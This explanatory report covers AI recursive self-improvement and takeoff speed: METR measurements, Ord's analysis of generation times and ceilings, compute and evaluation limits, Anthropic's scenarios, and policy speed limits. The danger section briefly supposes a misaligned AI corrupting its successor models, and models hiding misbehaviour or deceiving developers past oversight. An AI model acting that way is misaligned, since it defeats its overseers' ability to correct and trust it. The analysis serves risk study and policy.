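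METR responded by building longer and more open-ended tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving quickly and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

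The new tasks are closer to what research requires, but experts have to judge some of the results, and timing people on tasks that take several weeks is expensive. The alternative is to keep extrapolating from benchmarks, which can exaggerate what AI does in practice. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) finds that, at an 80% success rate, task lengths inferred from benchmarks are 33 times those in OpenAI's data on its own work.

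### What the next year could show

The pace of progress keeps rising in a compounding loop, but settles at its new level or falls back after a one-off gain. On dprkay's reading of METR's chart, Anthropic's scores are now rising by about 29 points a year. If they rise by about 29 points again next year, the past year's doubling of the pace could have been a one-off gain. If the pace nearly doubles again, they would rise by about 55 points, which would be consistent with a compounding loop. A smaller change would be hard to interpret because METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 comes from about a year of data, so random variation could hide an increase from 29 to 35 points.

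OpenAI and Google also use capable coding agents, so they provide another comparison. If such agents are the main cause of Anthropic's acceleration, both companies should speed up too, OpenAI for a second time. If only Anthropic stays on a faster path, nostalgebraist's account becomes more likely. The comparison could be misleading if a company hides or holds back its best models.

Tadepalli's explanation could be tested directly if companies reported the compute they use for experiments separately from what they use for final training runs and for running AI agents, perhaps in confidence to an evaluator such as METR. If progress kept accelerating while experiment compute grew at its old rate, that would be strong evidence that AI labour was responsible. If progress slowed whenever experiments became scarce, chips would be limiting the loop, even though METR saw no obvious bottleneck in 2026.

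METR could also repeat its randomised trial with each new model and add a group that works without AI. If each generation made researchers another 1.8 times as fast, including on tasks without a clear score, the total speed-up would soon exceed Cotra's tenfold figure. If the gains shrank with each generation, or appeared only on clearly scored tasks, AI's contribution to the acceleration would probably level off.

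In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) infer from METR's figures that AI is speeding up progress 1.7-fold, a level reached five months earlier than in *AI 2027*, their group's earlier scenario. Unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, they now expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" in 2027, meaning AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the best human researchers without AI. The forecast will have been wrong if companies still clearly need people for research at the end of 2027, though a slower compounding loop could still be under way.

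## What each limit would do to the speed of takeoff

A ceiling determines how far a takeoff can go, and the time it takes to get there depends on rate limits. Recursive self-improvement could end within months at only slightly above human level, or continue for decades and end far beyond it. The outcome depends on how many rounds of improvement are possible, how long each takes and how much capability each adds.

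### Why explosive growth need not reach infinity

A quantity that grows exponentially always takes the same time to double. If each doubling takes less time than the last, the standard equation for the software loop gives infinite capability at a fixed date, which mathematicians call a singularity. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that this result comes from the form of that equation. Other kinds of growth are faster than exponential but never reach infinity. For example, if a system's capability starts at 10 and is squared every year, it grows to 100, then 10,000, then 100 million. This eventually outpaces any exponential, but capability is finite at every date.

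Growth of this kind becomes the normal case once the model includes generation time, the time each cycle of improvement takes. If every generation takes at least a week, at most 52 can finish in a year. Each adds a finite amount, however large, so the year's total is also finite. A singularity would need infinitely many generations in a finite time, so the generation time would have to shrink towards zero.

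The time each generation takes would also have to shrink fast enough. If the nth generation takes 1/n years, the first ten take 2.9 years and the first million take 14.4, and the total keeps growing without limit. If the nth takes 1/2ⁿ years, all of them fit into a single year, and capability becomes infinite even if each generation adds only a fixed amount. Ord concludes that a singularity depends almost entirely on shortening the time per generation, and that larger gains per generation can't make up for generations that stay slow.

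### Solomonoff's example, with a minimum time and a ceiling

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the loop that Chalmers later used as an example. The first doubling of computer speed takes 2 years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so speed becomes infinite at the end of year 4.

Now suppose that no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to start making a new chip. The first four doublings go as before, so speed reaches 16 times its starting level by year 3.75. After that, every doubling takes three months, which is ordinary exponential growth at a rate of 16-fold a year. By year 5, speed is 512 times its starting level.

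Adding a ceiling shows how the two kinds of limit interact.

| Ceiling | Years to reach it, no minimum time | Three-month minimum | One-year minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-fold | 3.75 | 3.75 | 5 |
| Thousandfold | 4.0 | 5.25 | 11 |
| Millionfold | 4.0 | 7.75 | 21 |

A higher ceiling takes longer to reach if there is a minimum time, but without one it makes almost no difference to when the takeoff ends. The three-month minimum doesn't delay the 16-fold takeoff at all, so a rate limit of this kind gives people extra time only if the ceiling is high.

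Ord thinks a minimum generation time is particularly likely. Some loops take decades, such as inventing a successor to the machines that print the most advanced chips. A loop that improves the initial training of models takes months. An agent can redesign the software around its model in seconds, but that software is only a small part of what makes AI better at research, and this loop would probably soon run out of improvements if the model stayed the same.

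He therefore suggests that an intelligence explosion could have four phases. In the first, people do the research and capability grows exponentially at the human pace. In the second, the generation time falls as AI takes over the research, and growth becomes faster than exponential. In the third, the generation time stops falling and growth is exponential again, but at a much higher rate. In the fourth, capability levels off at a ceiling. If AI caused the doubling of pace that METR estimated at Anthropic, the company may be early in the second phase.

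The third phase depends on each generation improving capability by a constant percentage. If each adds only a constant amount, capability rises in a straight line once the generation time stops falling.

The ceiling in the last phase could be any of those described earlier, from the limits of physics to weaknesses in the AI that started the process. Two explosions could therefore end at different levels, even if they were equally fast at first.

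Measurements taken during an explosion can't easily show which path it is on. Suppose capability grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the third. If the pattern continued, capability would be about 300 times as high after a year but would never become infinite. Cotra writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if Anthropic's acceleration compounds. By Ord's argument, a year of rising growth is some evidence for such a path but can't confirm it, because the outcome depends on how returns and generation time change at capability levels nobody has observed.

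### What the practical limits would do

An evaluator that never changes puts a practical ceiling on self-improvement, while one that people can replace only limits its speed. If people need six months to write and check a harder set of research tasks, the loop can use only two new sets a year, even if agents run a thousand experiments a day. Neither limit is serious where a proof checker or a timer can judge the work, so poor evaluation would mostly confine rapid improvement to fields with good checks.

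Distribution shift would probably slow the loop. In the best design that Wolf and colleagues tested, the nth reward model needed n times as much training as the first. If this training determined the length of each round and the first round took a week, a company could complete only nine rounds in a year, because the tenth would end in week 55. Generations would get longer, whereas a singularity requires them to get shorter. The company could keep every round to a week by using more compute, but the tenth round would need ten times as much as the first.

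A shortage of compute could produce a burst of progress followed by a return to something like the present pace. Suppose unlimited AI labour could make research only six times as fast on a fixed stock of chips, as the manufacturing figure used by Epoch AI implies. At that cap, research effort could grow only as fast as the supply of chips, which has recently grown about 3.3-fold a year. With a returns ratio of 1, software efficiency would eventually grow at the same rate, close to the threefold yearly growth that Cunningham and colleagues assumed for the recent past. The burst would leave software six times as efficient as it would otherwise have been, equivalent to about a year and a half of growth at that rate. If the supply of chips stopped growing, efficiency would grow linearly instead. All of this assumes a cap, which may not exist if better algorithms also let experiments need less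 compute.

A lack of outside data would stop a closed loop, but in practice it would mostly slow work outside AI research and the hardware stages of an intelligence explosion. Anthropic points out that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use".

These limits can also act together, because a generation isn't finished until every necessary step is, including the slowest. Suppose a generation needs one day of coding, two weeks of experiments, a three-month training run and a month of human review, for a total of about 135 days. Making coding and review instantaneous would still leave about 104 days.

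### A takeoff in some fields and not in others

If evaluation is the main limit, AI could become far better than people at mathematics and programming while improving slowly elsewhere. Suppose each round of improvement raises some measure of skill by 10%. A round might take a week in a field where a program checks the results, and six months in a field where people have to judge them. After two years, the measure would have risen about 20,000-fold in the first field and by 46% in the second.

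The gap would probably be smaller in practice because skills partly carry over, as they did from mathematics to open-ended chat in experiments by Yin and colleagues. But some gap already exists. AI systems have proved conjectures that specialists could not, while the agents that Kirgis and colleagues tested could not write an acceptable research paper on an open-ended question.

The same unevenness could make an explosion look more general than it is. Ord gives the example of measuring an AI by how long it works between mistakes. A system that gets 99% of tasks right averages one mistake per 100 tasks, and one that gets 99.9% right averages one per 1,000. At 100%, the time between mistakes is infinite, but the system has only become perfectly reliable at the tasks in the test. METR's time horizon could similarly go to infinity while AI still lacked creativity or the ability to learn continually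 from experience.

Even unlimited effective compute might not make AI better than people at everything. Much recent progress has come from reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked, and Ord thinks performance may level off on other tasks. A takeoff confined to checkable tasks could still speed up AI research, because much of that research is checkable. But people would have to supply the judgement for the rest, and their speed would limit how fast AI could improve.

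### Anthropic's three futures

Anthropic describes three possible futures, which correspond to different limits. In the first, progress stalls for lack of research judgement, chips or electricity. In the second, AI does most of AI development, while people still set the direction and judge the results. In the third, AI systems build their successors without people, and the pace depends on the supply of compute and on how quickly the systems find more efficient methods.

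The company thinks the second future is the most likely outcome on present evidence. It imagines 100-person organisations that do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000 people, a gain of a hundredfold to a thousandfold. By Amdahl's law, a hundredfold gain is possible only if people do no more than 1% of the original work, and a thousandfold gain only if they do no more than 0.1%. If people kept the 5% share considered earlier, the gain would stop at twentyfold. Gains of a hundredfold or more therefore require AI to take over most of the choosing and judging as well, which would bring the second future close to the third.

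In the third future, Anthropic expects that most people would still experience change only as fast as bottlenecks such as clinical trials and elections allow, even if AI research ran at the speed of computers. A fast takeoff in capability could therefore come years before equally large changes in the economy. That would leave time to adapt to some effects, but not to those that need only software, such as cyberattacks.

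### Why limited acceleration can still be dangerous

Most of the danger would remain without a singularity, or even without accelerating growth. Ord considers a constant tenfold speed-up, in which each year brings ten years of progress at the human pace. A three-month safety review would then span two and a half years of such progress. A company three months behind the leader would trail by the same amount of progress, which could let the leader win outright.

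Larger jumps between models would also give society less chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful systems before much more powerful ones arrived. If a misaligned AI built the next model, it could deliberately corrupt that model and all its successors. Anthropic describes a less deliberate version, in which the rare misalignment in today's models becomes more frequent and harder to understand with each generation.

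Practical limits could make takeoff more dangerous if they slow safety research more than capability research. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) argues that safety research may be harder to speed up because safety is harder to measure. Capability can be scored by how many problems a model solves, but a model that shows less misbehaviour may only have become better at hiding it. If automation made capability research ten times as fast and safety research twice as fast, one year would bring ten years' worth of capability research and two years' worth of safety research.

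A weak evaluator would then slow safety research, the work that most needs to keep up. The TASTE study offers some evidence of this problem, since the best model's choices between safety proposals were barely distinguishable from guessing. However, Anthropic's agents made rapid progress on weak supervision once researchers had given them a way to score results. Safety research can probably speed up a great deal where such scoring is possible, but a score for known failures can't show whether a model has learned a new way to deceive its developers.

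Chan and colleagues define the "oversight gap" as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. Automation could widen the gap, because agents produce more work than people can check and researchers lose their detailed knowledge of the code. It could also narrow the gap, because agents leave extensive records, companies can monitor them continuously in a way no human employee would accept, and AI can do some of the checking. These benefits depend on companies using the time they save for oversight rather than for building the next model faster.

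### Whether the limits buy time

The opposing view is that practical limits make a takeoff safer because they give people time to react. If every generation takes several months to train, developers can study each model before it helps build the next, and governments can see what the intermediate systems do. Fields where progress is slow also give institutions time. Anthropic says the first of its three futures would leave governments and societies the most time to adapt.

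This is a good reason to welcome such limits, but how much time they provide depends on when they take effect. Davidson estimates that compute would hardly limit research until AI labour had grown by several orders of magnitude. By then, AI could already be far more capable than people at many tasks. A limit can also disappear suddenly. If poor evaluators held back progress for three years while companies kept adding chips, a better evaluator could let the self-improvement loop use all those chips at once.

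People also have to use the time a slower takeoff gives them. Anthropic's Project Glasswing used Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws in the world's most important software. In the project's first weeks, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, and fixing them quickly enough became harder than finding them. Defenders would therefore have a lot of catching up to do even if capabilities stopped improving today.

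### Limits that policy could use

Governments and companies can impose a limit instead of waiting for a natural one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on companies to improve capabilities more slowly so that work on reducing the risks could keep up. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, though he still considers a complete pause infeasible and undesirable.

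Amodei's proposed speed limit is a waiting period that lengthens the generation time. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build successors, although he recommends 60 to 90 days. The company also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. According to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, safety and security researchers may still use a new model during the 14 days. That exemption gives safety work a small head start, which helps with the imbalance Chan and colleagues describe.

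A wait of this length would probably not slow a takeoff much. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, added waiting periods to the latest takeoff model from the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The delays are short because research continues during each wait with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. If all research stopped instead, ten generations with a 60-day wait would lose 600 days. These figures come from a single model, and both delays are less than the year or two Amodei aims to gain. Ord's analysis also implies that a fixed delay rules out a singularity but still allows growth faster than exponential.

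Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests another kind of ceiling, a temporary one. Companies would adopt "common limits" on capability and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. One possible measure of capability is pretraining loss, which shows how well a model predicts text before later training stages. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) gives Anthropic's own figures in response and supports developing shared measures. Loss is hard to distort by tuning a model to benchmarks, but it doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a limit on loss alone would leave companies free to keep improving models in the later stages.

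Any of these rules would work better if outsiders knew how fast the loop was running. Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. A fall from three months to three weeks would be a warning even if benchmarks had become too easy to show acceleration. Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up confidential reporting on how companies divide their compute, possibly publishing only industry-wide totals. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* already gives a snapshot of the company's compute allocation, the share of its research done by AI, and how well it oversees its agents.

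Governments could also limit experiment compute directly. How well this would work depends on whether AI labour can replace experiments, a question on which takeoff forecasts also disagree. With Tadepalli's weights, halving experiment compute slows software progress by 27%, and halving the rate of progress would take a cut of almost 80%. If labour and compute are strong complements (σ = 0.5, with equal weights) and AI has already made labour ten times as plentiful, halving compute slows progress by 48%. A cap would therefore have the least effect if AI labour can easily replace experiments, which is also when a software explosion is most likely.

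Enforcement would be difficult. Anthropic says it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same, but notes that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos. Small experiments would be even harder to detect, since the smallest models that Lourie and colleagues used train in under an hour on one chip. A cap enforced only on large clusters would mainly slow research on training data and complex abilities, which still needs large models. Much of the work on network design could continue.
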